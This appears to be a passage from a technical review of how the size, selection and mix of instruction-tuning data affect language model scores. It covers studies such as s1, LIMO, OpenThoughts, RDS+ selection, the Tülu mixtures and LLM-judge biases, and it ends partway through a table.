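The values of b also depend on the training data, not just the skill. Raghavendra and colleagues trained models for IFEval on both Conifer and Dolly. Conifer's prompts contain many explicit constraints, as IFEval's do, while Dolly's are plain requests such as how to start running. The curve for Conifer is steeper in all three models. The estimates are also fairly imprecise. When the researchers fitted Llama-3-8B again to compare model sizes, they got 13.5 for Conifer instead of 11.9.

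The rise looks reliable. Raghavendra and colleagues used smaller batches for smaller datasets, so even 100 examples gave the model about 150 parameter updates. This makes undertraining a less likely explanation for the rise than in some other series. They found a similar trend on GSM1k, a newer set of school problems, so Llama-3-8B is unlikely to have just memorised the test. In their error analysis, they link the later gains to better reasoning, and they warn that an LLM judge's win rates can miss such gains.

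### Twelve kinds of task with the same judge

In the experiments above, each skill had its own test, so mathematics scores might keep rising for longer than chat scores only because GSM8K is a more sensitive test than MT-Bench. Ji, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction Data Scaling on Large Language Models*, avoided this difference by using one judge for all skills. They trained BELLE models on 200,000, 600,000, 1 million and 2 million Chinese examples written by ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 Turbo then graded the models' answers to 12 types of prompt from 0 to 1, with between 142 and 200 prompts of each type.

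| Type of task | How the score responded to more data |
|---|---|
| Brainstorming | Best at 200,000 examples |
| Translation | Already good at 200,000 |
| Rewriting | Good at 600,000 |
| Generating texts such as articles or emails | Rose until 1 million, then levelled off |
| Extraction, classification, summarisation | Still rising at 2 million |
| Closed question answering (from a given passage) | Still rising at 2 million |
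| Open question answering (from the model's own knowledge) | Still rising at 2 million |
| Mathematics, code, step-by-step reasoning | Rose until 1 million, then stayed flat at a low level |

All of these curves used the same judge and training sets, so a change of judge cannot explain why they differ. The type of task clearly matters, but a single judge can still score some tasks more generously than others. Ji and colleagues make this point about brainstorming, which has no clear standard for a good answer and on which ChatGPT tends to give high scores. An extraction task has a more definite answer, so the judge can detect improvements more easily. The early plateau for brainstorming could therefore come from the skill, the grading, or both.

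Translation is easier to explain. Ji and colleagues think the ability came from their starting model, Bloomz-7B1-mt, a multilingual model that had already been instruction-tuned on many tasks. That earlier tuning probably affects the other curves too. The dataset sizes refer to the whole mixture, so a training set of 2 million examples contains far fewer than 2 million translation examples.

The flat result for mathematics seems to contradict Dong and colleagues, who found gains at every step with a model of about the same size. Ji and colleagues suspect that their own model was too small or that ChatGPT had written poor training data for mathematics and code. The second explanation fits better, since Dong and colleagues used a filtered set of solutions. A model may well learn less arithmetic from two million examples with frequent mistakes than from 100,000 that mostly reach the right answer.

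### Long reasoning from a thousand examples

Since 2025, much of the work on supervised training has focused on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Each training example is a question with a complete reasoning trace, usually from a stronger model. Two of the best-known results closely parallel LIMA.

For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had a Gemini model write a reasoning trace for each. They removed questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, then selected 1,000 of the rest for quality, difficulty and variety. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this selection and, for comparison, on the full set and on 1,000 random examples. They tested the resulting models on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), 500 problems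 from MATH, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random examples | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 selected examples | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 examples | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Training on the 1,000 selected examples worked about as well as training on the full set and took 7 hours of GPU time instead of 394. On AIME, the small set scored 50.0% and the full set 53.3%, a difference of one problem. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points in favour of the small set to 20 points in favour of the full set, so the results don't rule out a sizeable benefit from more data.

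The row for random examples shows that more data did help. Going from a random thousand examples to all 59,000 raised the scores on all three tests, including by five problems out of 30 on AIME and six percentage points on GPQA. Careful selection made up for most of the difference.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on just 817 examples, chosen from tens of millions of mathematics problems, and raised its AIME 2024 score from 16.5% to 57.1%. The same model scored 50.2% when trained on 114,000 examples from OpenThoughts, an open reasoning dataset, and only 6.5% when trained on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath.

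The NuminaMath result is weak evidence about quantity because the two sets also differ in the kind of solution they contain. NuminaMath solutions show ordinary step-by-step working, whereas LIMO solutions are long and include repeated checks. Solution quality also affected scores when the problems stayed the same. Ye and colleagues trained on 500 fixed problems with solutions of five quality grades, and the best solutions gave an AIME score about 15 points higher than the worst.

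### Long reasoning from a million examples

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, reached a different conclusion with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a reasoning dataset, most of them with 31,600 examples. They also trained on sets of different sizes, from 316 examples upwards, and scores rose strongly as the sets grew. They therefore built a set of 1.2 million examples, with 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science.

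On three mathematics tests (AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH500), the untuned model averages 46.3. Training on 31,600 mathematics examples raised the average to 71.6, and training on the 1.2-million-example set raised it to 84.2. On three coding tests, the average rose from 17.3 to 29.5 with 31,600 code examples and to 42.6 with the large set. These scores give only a rough estimate of the gain from more examples, because the large set also mixes subjects. However, the same teacher model wrote the reasoning traces, and the gains are far larger than the measurement error.

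The rise is too slow to show up in a small experiment. Between 31,600 and 850,000 mathematics examples, the average gain is about 2.6 points per doubling. In one comparison, Guha and colleagues doubled a mathematics set from 31,600 to 63,200 examples, and the average rose from 64.8 to 65.6, with a standard error of 0.9 on each score, which would look like saturation if seen alone.

Variety mattered less here than in the chat experiments. With a fixed total of 31,600 examples, drawing code questions from the two best sources gave a higher average than drawing them from sixteen (41.3 against 36.4). Collecting up to 16 different answers to each question also worked well, and it let the team reach 1.2 million examples with fewer questions. The mathematics set of Dong and colleagues is similar, and this result may explain why extra solutions to old questions still helped their 7B model somewhat.

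Some of the apparent effect of more data may come from more training. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo3-7B either for 128 epochs on 400 reasoning examples or for one epoch on 51,200. Both runs processed 51,200 examples, counting repeats. The model trained on 400 repeated examples scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on AIME and GPQA. Improvement stopped once the model had fully memorised the training set.

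Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that comparing dataset sizes at a fixed number of epochs understates the value of small sets, at least for long reasoning. They don't show that 400 examples are enough, because they held the total amount of training fixed, and a developer with a large budget could train for many epochs on a large set too.

### What the starting models already knew

The small-data and large-data results conflict less than they appear to. s1 and LIMO start from a model with 32 billion parameters, while OpenThoughts starts from one with 7 billion. All three studies use "Instruct" models that Alibaba's Qwen team had already tuned. The thousand examples add to that earlier training, so these results do not show that a base model needs only a thousand examples to learn to reason.

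Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model was exposed to a great deal of reasoning in pretraining and that their examples only activate the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the claim more firmly, saying the s1 result reveals that reasoning capability is latent in the pretrained weights. In an experiment that bears directly on this, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same LIMO examples. This older model has the same size and architecture, but its pretraining included less high-quality material on mathematics and code. It scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for the newer model.

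This is good evidence that a small set works only if the starting model is ready for it. But the two Qwen models also differ in the tuning they received after pretraining, so we can't tell which part of the preparation mattered. Ye and colleagues also didn't train the older model on a large set, so it is unclear whether 100,000 examples would have closed the gap.

Findings about wrong answers in training data also fit the idea that the model is learning a way of working more than new facts. The s1 team graded only 53.6% of the solutions in its selected thousand as correct. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of removing wrong answers and found no significant benefit. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), cites work in which reasoning that a language model had paraphrased, even with errors, was better training material than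 reasoning that people had constructed by hand.

### Agents that use a terminal

Agent tasks are a harder test of the idea that a few examples are enough, because the model has to act in many steps and respond to what happens. In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. Each training example is a record of another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, working on such a task. They tested the trained models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, such as compiling code or configuring a system, and uses programs to check the results.

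The 8B and 14B models were trained on 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 100% of the synthetic tasks. The full set has 264,207 examples, so even the 1% sample is more than twice the size of LIMA's training set. Scores rose with more data for both models, and the 14B model gained more. Neither model was trained on an amount between 10% and 100%, so the scores could have levelled off anywhere between about 26,000 and 264,000 examples.

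Other results in the same study suggest that the 8B model did level off. It scored 12.4% with the 139,841 examples that Pi and colleagues had built from a list of terminal skills. Adding 124,366 synthetic examples of another kind left the score at 12.4%, and adding a further 226,313 adapted from mathematics, coding and software-repair datasets raised it to only 13.0%. Each score has an uncertainty of about two points. The added examples were different in kind from the first set, so they may just have been less useful.

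Discarding failed attempts sharply lowered the 8B model's score, to 5.1%. This left only the 83,448 synthetic examples in which DeepSeek-V3.2 had passed the task's checks. Pi and colleagues think the model learns from the failures what errors look like and how to recover from them. The filtered set is also less than a third the size of the full set, but size alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because about 140,000 examples worked as well as the full set.

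Before this training, Qwen3-8B completed 2.5% of the tasks and Qwen3-32B completed 3.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. After training on the full collection, they completed 13.0% and 27.4%. The larger model must have had some advantage that did not show in its first score. The test's format may have hidden part of that advantage, because it requires every command in a fixed structure that the untuned models may have handled poorly. But even after training on half a million examples, the 32B model solved none of the benchmark's four mathematics tasks or seven scientific computing tasks.

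## What happens to a broad average as one mixed dataset grows?

Developers usually train a general assistant on one large mixture of chat, mathematics, code and other material, and judge it by its average score across a broad set of tests. When the mixture grows, each skill receives only a share of the new examples. The average can rise because scores on a single test improved, or stay flat while some scores rise and others fall. Ivison and colleagues studied this by training Llama 2 7B on sets of 10,000 to 2.5 million examples and on their whole pool of 5.8 million.

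### A pool that is mostly FLAN

The pool contains everything from the datasets behind Tülu 2 except exact duplicates. Its 5,817,792 examples are spread very unevenly across sources. Open Orca, which consists of FLAN questions with longer answers by OpenAI's models, makes up 71%, and two parts of FLAN itself make up another 23%. ShareGPT conversations account for under 2%, and LIMA's data is a tiny fraction.

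Ivison and colleagues drew two kinds of random sample from this pool. In an unbalanced sample, every example has the same chance of selection, so the mix stays the same at every size. A balanced sample takes equal numbers from each of the twelve sources. When a source runs out, the remaining sources share what is left of its quota.

Small sources run out early, so the balanced mix changes as the sample grows. Applying the rule to the published size of each source gives roughly these shares:

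| Sources | 10,000 | 326,000 | 2.5 million | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat data with answers by chatbots (ShareGPT, Evol-Instruct, GPT-4 Alpaca) | 27% | 42% | 12% | 5% |
| Chat data written by people (Dolly, Open Assistant, LIMA) | 27% | 7% | 1% | 0.4% |
| FLAN and Open Orca | 27% | 42% | 86% | 94% |
| Code, scientific papers and a few fixed answers | 18% | 8% | 1% | 0.5% |

A balanced sample of about 775,000 examples already contains all the chat data in the pool, and larger samples add only examples from FLAN and Open Orca. Results above that size therefore don't measure the effect of more chat data.

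### Seven scores at two sizes

The paper gives a score for each test at 10,000 and 326,000 examples, but only averages at the other sizes. The scores for random sampling are means of three runs, each with a new random sample. The last column comes from a single run with a selection method called RDS+, explained below.

| Test | Unbalanced, 10,000 | Unbalanced, 326,000 | Balanced, 10,000 | Balanced, 326,000 | RDS+, 326,000 |
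|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.9 | 52.2 | 45.3 | 51.5 | 50.2 |
| GSM8K | 17.4 | 18.0 | 16.5 | 21.8 | 35.2 |
| BBH | 42.1 | 44.5 | 40.2 | 45.1 | 44.7 |
| TyDiQA | 53.2 | 55.3 | 50.9 | 50.7 | 56.3 |
| HumanEval | 26.8 | 25.7 | 28.2 | 32.2 | 35.1 |
| SQuAD | 83.6 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 87.9 | 89.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 15.1 | 33.9 | 29.0 | 43.2 | 45.6 |
| Average | 40.7 | 44.5 | 41.1 | 47.5 | 50.9 |

With balanced sampling, the average rises from 41.1 to 47.5. AlpacaEval gains 14.2 points, more than any other test, and accounts for about a third of the increase. SQuAD gains 9.9 points, some of which may come from the model learning to answer briefly. MMLU, GSM8K, BBH and HumanEval each gain between four and just over six points, while TyDiQA does not change.

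With unbalanced sampling, the average rises less, and AlpacaEval accounts for an even larger share of the rise, nearly three quarters. GSM8K gains only 0.6 points from 32 times as much data, and HumanEval and SQuAD fall slightly. Dong and colleagues saw GSM8K scores climb steeply when they trained on mathematics alone, so the skill had not saturated. Presumably too few of the added examples helped with mathematics.

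In these two random series, the chat metric gains more from added data than any other score, whereas the judge's grades in the LIMA paper were flat from the start.

### Was there too little chat data?

The uneven pool suggests an explanation. An unbalanced sample of 10,000 contains only about 550 chat examples, if we count the six sources in the first two rows of the table of shares. Such a model could easily have room to improve. The number of chat examples also fits the order of the four random results:

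| Training set | Chat examples (approximate) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced, 10,000 | 550 | 15.1 |
| Balanced, 10,000 | 5,400 | 29.0 |
| Unbalanced, 326,000 | 18,000 | 33.9 |
| Balanced, 326,000 | 161,000 | 43.2 |

But a shortage of chat examples can't be the whole explanation. The balanced set of 10,000 already had more than five times as many chat examples as LIMA, and the win rate still rose by 14 points as the dataset grew beyond that size.

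Another of the paper's experiments suggests that the kind of chat data matters more. Ivison and colleagues used RDS+ to choose 10,000 examples for AlpacaEval alone, and the resulting model reached a win rate of 53.5%, well above the 43.2% from 326,000 balanced examples. The model that scored 29.0% was trained on the same number of examples for the same number of steps as the 53.5% model, so neither factor explains its lower score.

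One likely factor is who wrote the answers. Ivison and colleagues note that training on data from GPT models improves AlpacaEval scores. As the balanced sample grows from 10,000 to 326,000 examples, the share of chat data with chatbot answers rises from 27% to 42%, while the share written by people falls from 27% to 7%. The Tülu 2 mixture has about as much chat data as the 326,000-example sample, but 112,000 of its examples come from ShareGPT, compared with about 46,000 in the balanced sample. The model trained on the Tülu 2 mixture has an AlpacaEval win rate of 54.4%. The paper uses the original AlpacaEval, which does not correct for length, so the long answers in ShareGPT may also raise the score.

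The late rise is therefore compatible with LIMA's early plateau on data from a single source. Drawing a larger random sample from this pool also changes what the model learns to imitate, and in balanced samples the proportions of the mix change too.

### How RDS+ chooses examples

RDS+ is a way of finding training examples that resemble the tests. Ivison and colleagues run Llama 2 7B over each example in the pool, both prompt and answer, and take the hidden states of the last layer. These are lists of numbers that the model computes at each token on the way to predicting the next one. A weighted average turns them into a single vector for the whole example:

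v = Σᵢ wᵢ · hᵢ, with wᵢ = i / (1 + 2 + … + L)

Here hᵢ is the hidden state at token i, and L is the number of tokens. For a text of three tokens, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Later tokens get more weight because the model processes text from left to right, so only their hidden states can reflect most of the text. In a comparison with 10,000 examples per test, this weighting gave an average of 46.4, compared with 45.8 for equal weights and 45.4 for the final token alone.

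The method also needs sample questions, called queries, for each test. It uses 8 for GSM8K, 50 for AlpacaEval and 500 for SQuAD, and none of them appear in the final test. RDS+ measures how similar each pool example is to each query by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

To build one training set for all seven tests, RDS+ first scores every pool example for each test. The score is the example's highest similarity to any of that test's queries. RDS+ then cycles through the tests, each time adding the highest-scoring example for that test that is not already in the set, until the set is full. In a set of 326,000 examples, about 46,600 are selected for each test.

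Taking turns matters because similarity scores are on different scales for different tests. Pool examples tend to score higher against GSM8K queries than against AlpacaEval queries. When Ivison and colleagues instead averaged the scores across tests, the result was 47.9 rather than 50.9, probably because the selected set had too much material useful for mathematics and too little for chat.

### The average can level off too

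Training on 326,000 examples selected by RDS+ gave an average of 50.9, and training on the whole pool gave 50.8, so the other 5.5 million examples did not raise the average. Training on more than a million RDS+ examples gave a higher average than the whole pool, so adding the rest lowered it.

With balanced random sampling from the same pool, the average reached only 47.5 at 326,000 examples. The full pool of 5.8 million scores about three points higher, so the average must still rise as the sample grows to include everything. Whether the average seems to have saturated at 326,000 therefore depends on which examples were added first.

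The seven scores can also change while their average stays flat. The whole pool has the same mix as an unbalanced sample. At 326,000 examples, the unbalanced model scored two points higher than the RDS+ model on MMLU and nearly twelve points lower on AlpacaEval. Training on the whole pool could well have had a similar effect, with a better MMLU score and a worse chat score canceling out in the average.

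Ivison and colleagues also trained seven specialist models, each on 10,000 examples that RDS+ had chosen for one test. The specialists average 50.5, each scored only on its own test. The single model trained on 326,000 examples beat the matching specialist on six tests, by less than three points each, and trailed by 7.9 points on AlpacaEval. For these tests, 10,000 well-chosen examples per test seem to provide most of the benefit available from this pool.

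Finding those examples requires a large pool. The specialists averaged 46.4 when RDS+ selected from 200,000 examples and 50.5 when it selected from the larger pool. The GSM8K specialist scored 20.9 with the small pool and 33.9 with the large one, although its training set was the same size. Balanced random sampling did not improve with the larger pool.

RDS+ takes its queries from the same tests that supply the final scores, an advantage a developer may not have in practice. Ivison and colleagues therefore tested it with other prompts as queries. Prompts from Arena-Hard gave an average of 50.4, close to the original result, and prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, gave 47.8. The Arena-Hard result did not hold in a second pool, where the same approach raised the chat score but lowered several others.

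Ivison and colleagues estimate that the selection also takes about as much computation as training on 1.9 million examples, because the model has to read the entire pool. They find that RDS+ is worth this computation only when selecting roughly 326,000 examples or more. For a small set, the same computation would be enough to train on a much larger random sample.

Most of the other selection methods they tried did worse than balanced random sampling at 326,000 examples. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues retested methods that don't use an outside model on datasets of around a million examples or more, and concluded that random selection is almost as good as any other method. A method's success at picking a few thousand examples from Alpaca is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on a large mixture.

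### Subsamples of the Tülu 3 mixture

Lambert and colleagues ran a simpler experiment with the 939,344 examples of the Tülu 3 mixture. They used stratified subsamples, which take the same fraction of every source, so the proportions stay fixed as the set grows, unlike in the balanced samples from the Tülu 2 pool.

The average continued to rise up to the full mixture, and GSM8K improved a great deal, but TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids repeating common misconceptions, fell as the data grew. The rise in the average is unlikely to be luck alone, since five runs of the 8B model on the full mixture with different random seeds all scored between 59.8 and 60.1. Lambert and colleagues stopped at 939,344 prompts to save their others for preference training, so the series does not show where the average would level off.

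It is not surprising that GSM8K gained so much, since mathematics makes up about 36% of the mixture. Lambert and colleagues also measured the effect of removing parts of the data from the 8B model's training set:

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | Average of 12 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 76.2 | 31.5 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 46.8 | 60.1 |
| Without mathematics data | 64.1 | 23.5 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 47.1 | 58.2 |
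| Without WildChat | 75.8 | 31.8 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 45.2 | 58.9 |
| Without "persona" data | 76.8 | 30.1 | 53.6 | 13.5 | 48.9 | 58.6 |

The "persona" data are synthetic examples in mathematics, coding and precise instruction following. Removing them lowers the IFEval score by 19 points but the average by only 1.5. Without the mathematics data, the model scores 12 points lower on GSM8K and 8 lower on MATH, but its average falls by less than two points.

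These results also suggest that the average rose with size because the mixture contains substantial data for many of the tests, so a larger subsample has more data for each of them. If most of the new examples had been useful for only one test, the average would have risen more slowly, even if that test had improved just as much.

A comparison with the older Tülu 2 mixture, on the same kind of base model, supports the same conclusion. The average was 48.3 with Tülu 2 and 60.1 with Tülu 3, which has nearly three times as many examples. IFEval rose by 30 points and GSM8K by 16, but MMLU moved only from 61.8 to 62.1, and DROP, a reading test, from 61.7 to 61.3. Lambert and colleagues had identified weak skills and collected new data for them, so most of the improvement probably comes from the content of the new data rather than the size of the dataset.

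### Adding the best examples first

In *Infinity Instruct*, Li, Du and colleagues (2025) describe a still larger collection, drawn mostly from a pool of more than 100 million open examples. The collection has 7.4 million examples mainly for "foundational" skills (knowledge, mathematics and code) and 1.5 million for chat. To test the effect of dataset size, they tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on increasing amounts of the data.

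To build the smaller sets, they scored every answer with a reward model, a model trained to predict how good an answer is, and kept the highest-scoring examples first within each of more than 15,000 skill labels. They avoided random sampling because they had found that uneven sampling made the results fluctuate. Chat and benchmark scores both rose continuously as the sets grew, and the gains were especially strong on GSM8K and MATH.

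Jiang and colleagues also added the best examples first, and on some of their test sets the score peaked and then fell. Here the score kept rising, which suggests that the lower-ranked examples in this collection were still good enough to be useful. If quality fell as the sets grew, extra examples of constant quality would have raised the score more than the curve shows. But that depends on the reward model ranking examples by their value for training. It might, for instance, put well-presented answers ahead of difficult mathematics, in which case part of the later growth in GSM8K and MATH scores would come from a change in the mix of examples.

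A separate experiment with Mistral-7B shows that a larger set does not always improve both kinds of score. Li and colleagues used earlier versions of their data, with 3 million foundational examples and 300,000 chat examples:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of knowledge, mathematics and code tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million foundational examples | 16.0 | 54.4 |
| 300,000 chat examples | 23.8 | 43.9 |
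| Both, mixed together | 22.3 | 50.9 |
| Foundational first, then chat | 25.5 | 52.0 |

The mixed set is eleven times as large as the chat set. Adding the 3 million foundational examples to the chat set raised the benchmark average by 7 points but lowered the chat score slightly. Adding the 300,000 chat examples to the foundational set raised the chat score by 6.3 points but lowered the benchmark average by 3.5. If the two scores were combined into one average, the weight given to chat would determine which set looks better.

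The last two rows use the same examples in a different order, and training on chat last gave higher scores on both measures. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that stronger foundational skills support better conversation. That may be right, but the last stage of training also tends to strongly affect a model's style, which would raise a chat score even if the earlier stage didn't help.

### Growing the number of tasks

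An earlier series of experiments measured dataset growth by the number of tasks rather than examples. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tuned five sizes of Google's T5 model on random selections of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks, and on the full collection of more than 1,800. The FLAN data in the Tülu 2 pool also comes from this collection.

The evaluation covered eight "held-in" tasks, which were part of every training set, and MMLU, which was held out of training. Scores on the held-in tasks peaked at around 200 training tasks and then declined, though larger models peaked later and declined less. The MMLU score kept rising roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of tasks, so each doubling added a similar number of points. Only the smallest model reached its best MMLU score with less than the full collection of tasks.

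These opposite curves come from the same training runs. Held-in performance probably declines because each of those eight tasks becomes a smaller part of the training as others are added. Larger models have more capacity to learn the new tasks without losing the old ones, which fits their smaller decline. This dilution doesn't affect MMLU because none of the training data was for it, and a wider range of tasks gives the model more practice with unfamiliar questions.

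Longpre and colleagues warn that their series counts all tasks as equal, although too many tasks from one source can bring little benefit. In their tests of the T5 model with 3 billion parameters, carefully weighting the sources raised the MMLU score from 45.4 to 50.3 without worked examples in the prompt. A developer could therefore add tasks and see a lower score because the proportions had become worse.

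### Comparing public datasets

A cheaper way to study dataset size is to compare models that different teams have trained on different public datasets. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) did this in *Style Outweighs Substance* using SOS-Bench, which contains about 152,000 questions from existing tests that have correct answers. It combines the results into scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The world knowledge score also covers mathematics, coding and reasoning.

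Larger datasets correlated with higher scores in all three categories, most strongly for instruction following. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the amount of data and the variety of prompts predict these scores better than the curation method. Scores on Arena-Hard, their chat metric, did not follow dataset size in the same way.

The pattern does not hold for every pair of datasets. Magpie has 450,000 examples and the Tülu 2 mixture about 330,000, but these are the scores after supervised training alone:

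| Dataset | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 mixture (330,000) | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Magpie (450,000) | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |

The smaller dataset has better scores in all three SOS-Bench categories, while the larger one does much better on the chat metric. With enough datasets, such exceptions can average out and leave a real trend, but it is hard to tell what produced it.

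Larger datasets tend to differ from smaller ones in more than size. A team that collects millions of examples will often draw on more sources and cover more skills than one that collects 50,000. It may also use a better model to write the answers, or include more questions that resemble the tests. Any of these could raise the scores. When datasets of different sizes are sampled from one pool, the sources and answer quality can stay the same, so there are fewer competing explanations for a rise.

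In the Flan data, adding tasks within one collection improved the model, but comparing different collections can suggest the opposite. Longpre and colleagues also tuned the 3-billion-parameter T5 model on collections from other teams. Super-Natural Instructions, with 1,556 tasks and about 5 million examples, gave an MMLU score of 35.6, while the original FLAN, with only 62 tasks and about 4.4 million examples, gave 41.4.

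Feuer and colleagues also compared general datasets with specialised ones. A model trained on Bagel, a general set of 4 million examples, scored 18.6 on coding, while one trained on Replete Coder, a coding set of 2.8 million, scored 5.3. The researchers took this as a sign that size is not much use without variety. But Bagel also includes preference training, so the difference may not come from its supervised examples alone. A model trained on MetaMath, a set of 400,000 mathematics examples, scored 12.6 on coding, which suggests that Replete Coder may just be a poor dataset.

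The training runs also differed. Feuer and colleagues trained their own Llama 3 8B models for two epochs or 10,000 steps, whichever came first, so training may have stopped before two full passes through the largest datasets. Other models came from public repositories, and their training settings were not always known.

To see how much this mattered, they trained their own models on three datasets and compared them with models that other teams had trained on the same data. They describe the results as quite similar, but their UltraChat model averaged 18.5 across six skills, while another team's averaged 14.1. This 4.4-point difference is about as large as the widest gap between datasets in their own runs, which scored 18.5, 21.9 and 22.8.

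## Why do chat metrics and broad averages disagree about the same models?

Public instruction datasets differ widely in which scores they improve. Wang and colleagues tuned LLaMA 13B on twelve of them and on two mixtures. ShareGPT conversations gave the highest AlpacaEval win rate, 70.5%, against 56.5% for a mixture of seven datasets that included ShareGPT. But the mixture had the higher average across six scores, 45.2 to 42.0.

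That average includes AlpacaEval, which narrows the gap. The last column of this table leaves the win rate out:

| Training data | AlpacaEval | Average of six scores | Average without AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 33.6 |
| ShareGPT | 70.5 | 42.0 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 Alpaca | 63.1 | 37.6 | 32.5 |
| Open Assistant | 58.1 | 36.9 | 32.6 |
| Mixture of seven datasets | 56.5 | 45.2 | 42.9 |
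| Worked reasoning (CoT) | 6.0 | 33.9 | 39.5 |
| FLAN V2 | 3.2 | 29.8 | 35.1 |

Removing AlpacaEval from the average roughly doubles the mixture's lead over ShareGPT, from 3.2 points to 6.7, and reverses some other rankings. For example, GPT-4 Alpaca beats the worked-reasoning set on the six-score average but trails it by seven points on the other five tests, where it scores slightly below the untuned base model.

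### Long answers and word overlap

Part of the disagreement comes from how some tests score long answers. This is clearest in the 65-billion-parameter models, where the model trained on ShareGPT matched or beat the one trained on the mixture on MMLU, GSM8K, BBH and HumanEval. It fell behind only on TyDiQA, the multilingual reading test, where it scored 31.6, compared with 56.6 for the mixture-trained model and 56.8 for the untuned base model.

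Wang and colleagues suggest that models forget some of their multilingual ability when the training data contains little besides English. Wordiness may also be responsible. The average answer in their copy of ShareGPT has 358 tokens, and TyDiQA scores an answer by the words it shares with a short reference answer:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. Suppose the reference has three words and the model gives a correct 32-word answer that includes all three. Recall is 1, but precision is 3/32, so the score is 0.17.

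One of the models that Ivison and colleagues trained scored 17.0 out of 100 on SQuAD, which uses the same kind of scoring. They had chosen its training data with IFD, which divides the loss on an answer given its prompt by the loss on the answer alone. A high ratio means that the prompt gives little help in predicting the answer, and selecting by this ratio favoured ShareGPT conversations. Selecting the examples with the highest loss favoured FLAN's short answers. The table compares both methods with balanced random sampling and with RDS+, which selects examples resembling the tests. Every training set has about 326,000 examples from the Tülu 2 pool.

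| Selection method | AlpacaEval | SQuAD | TyDiQA | Average of seven scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | 45.6 | 89.0 | 56.3 | 50.9 |
| Balanced random | 43.2 | 87.9 | 50.7 | 47.5 |
| IFD | 57.4 | 17.0 | 39.5 | 35.7 |
| Highest loss | 5.6 | 80.3 | 49.4 | 36.6 |

IFD beats RDS+ by 12 points on AlpacaEval but trails it by 15 on the average. SQuAD accounts for more than two thirds of that 15-point gap. Every SQuAD prompt included the relevant article and three solved questions, so the IFD-trained model probably could still find the answers but gave them in long replies. Reading a sample of those replies would show whether this is right.

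Without SQuAD, IFD averages 38.9, still below balanced random sampling at 40.8 and RDS+ at 44.5. IFD's model also scored lower than balanced random sampling's on MMLU (45.7 versus 51.5) and HumanEval (27.7 versus 32.2), where long answers should matter much less.

IFD and the highest-loss method have almost the same average, but the IFD model wins most of its AlpacaEval comparisons, while the highest-loss model wins almost none.

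The average does not always fall this much when the chat score improves. The next table shows how the scores changed in each pool when Ivison and colleagues ran RDS+ with prompts from Arena-Hard instead of sample questions from the seven tests.

| Score | Tülu 2 pool | Tülu 3 pool |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 45.6 → 59.4 | 80.2 → 84.5 |
| Average of seven scores | 50.9 → 50.4 | 76.1 → 67.3 |
| Average without AlpacaEval | 51.8 → 48.9 | 75.5 → 64.5 |

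With the Tülu 2 pool, the higher win rate nearly made up for modest losses elsewhere. With the Tülu 3 pool, the win rate had less room to rise, and the average fell by almost nine points. SQuAD and TyDiQA account for about three quarters of that fall, while GSM8K improved slightly. How much a developer gives up for a better chat score therefore depends on the available data, though the two experiments also used different base models and training set sizes, which may explain part of the difference.

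### What an LLM judge rewards

Feuer and colleagues studied the other side of the disagreement, the judge's preferences. They changed the instructions for Arena-Hard so that the judge rated five qualities separately and also gave an overall verdict. They then measured how closely each rating followed the overall score across a group of models. The figures are average correlations for four judges, where 1 is a perfect match:

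| Quality | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The high correlation for style does not show that style determines the verdict. Correctness has a high correlation too, and a judge that likes an answer may rate it well on everything. The models also ranged from GPT-4 versions down to the very small OPT-125M, and such a wide range tends to raise all the correlations.

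A second experiment gives better evidence because it changed one quality at a time. Feuer and colleagues altered every answer from their highest-scoring model in the same way and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers again.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
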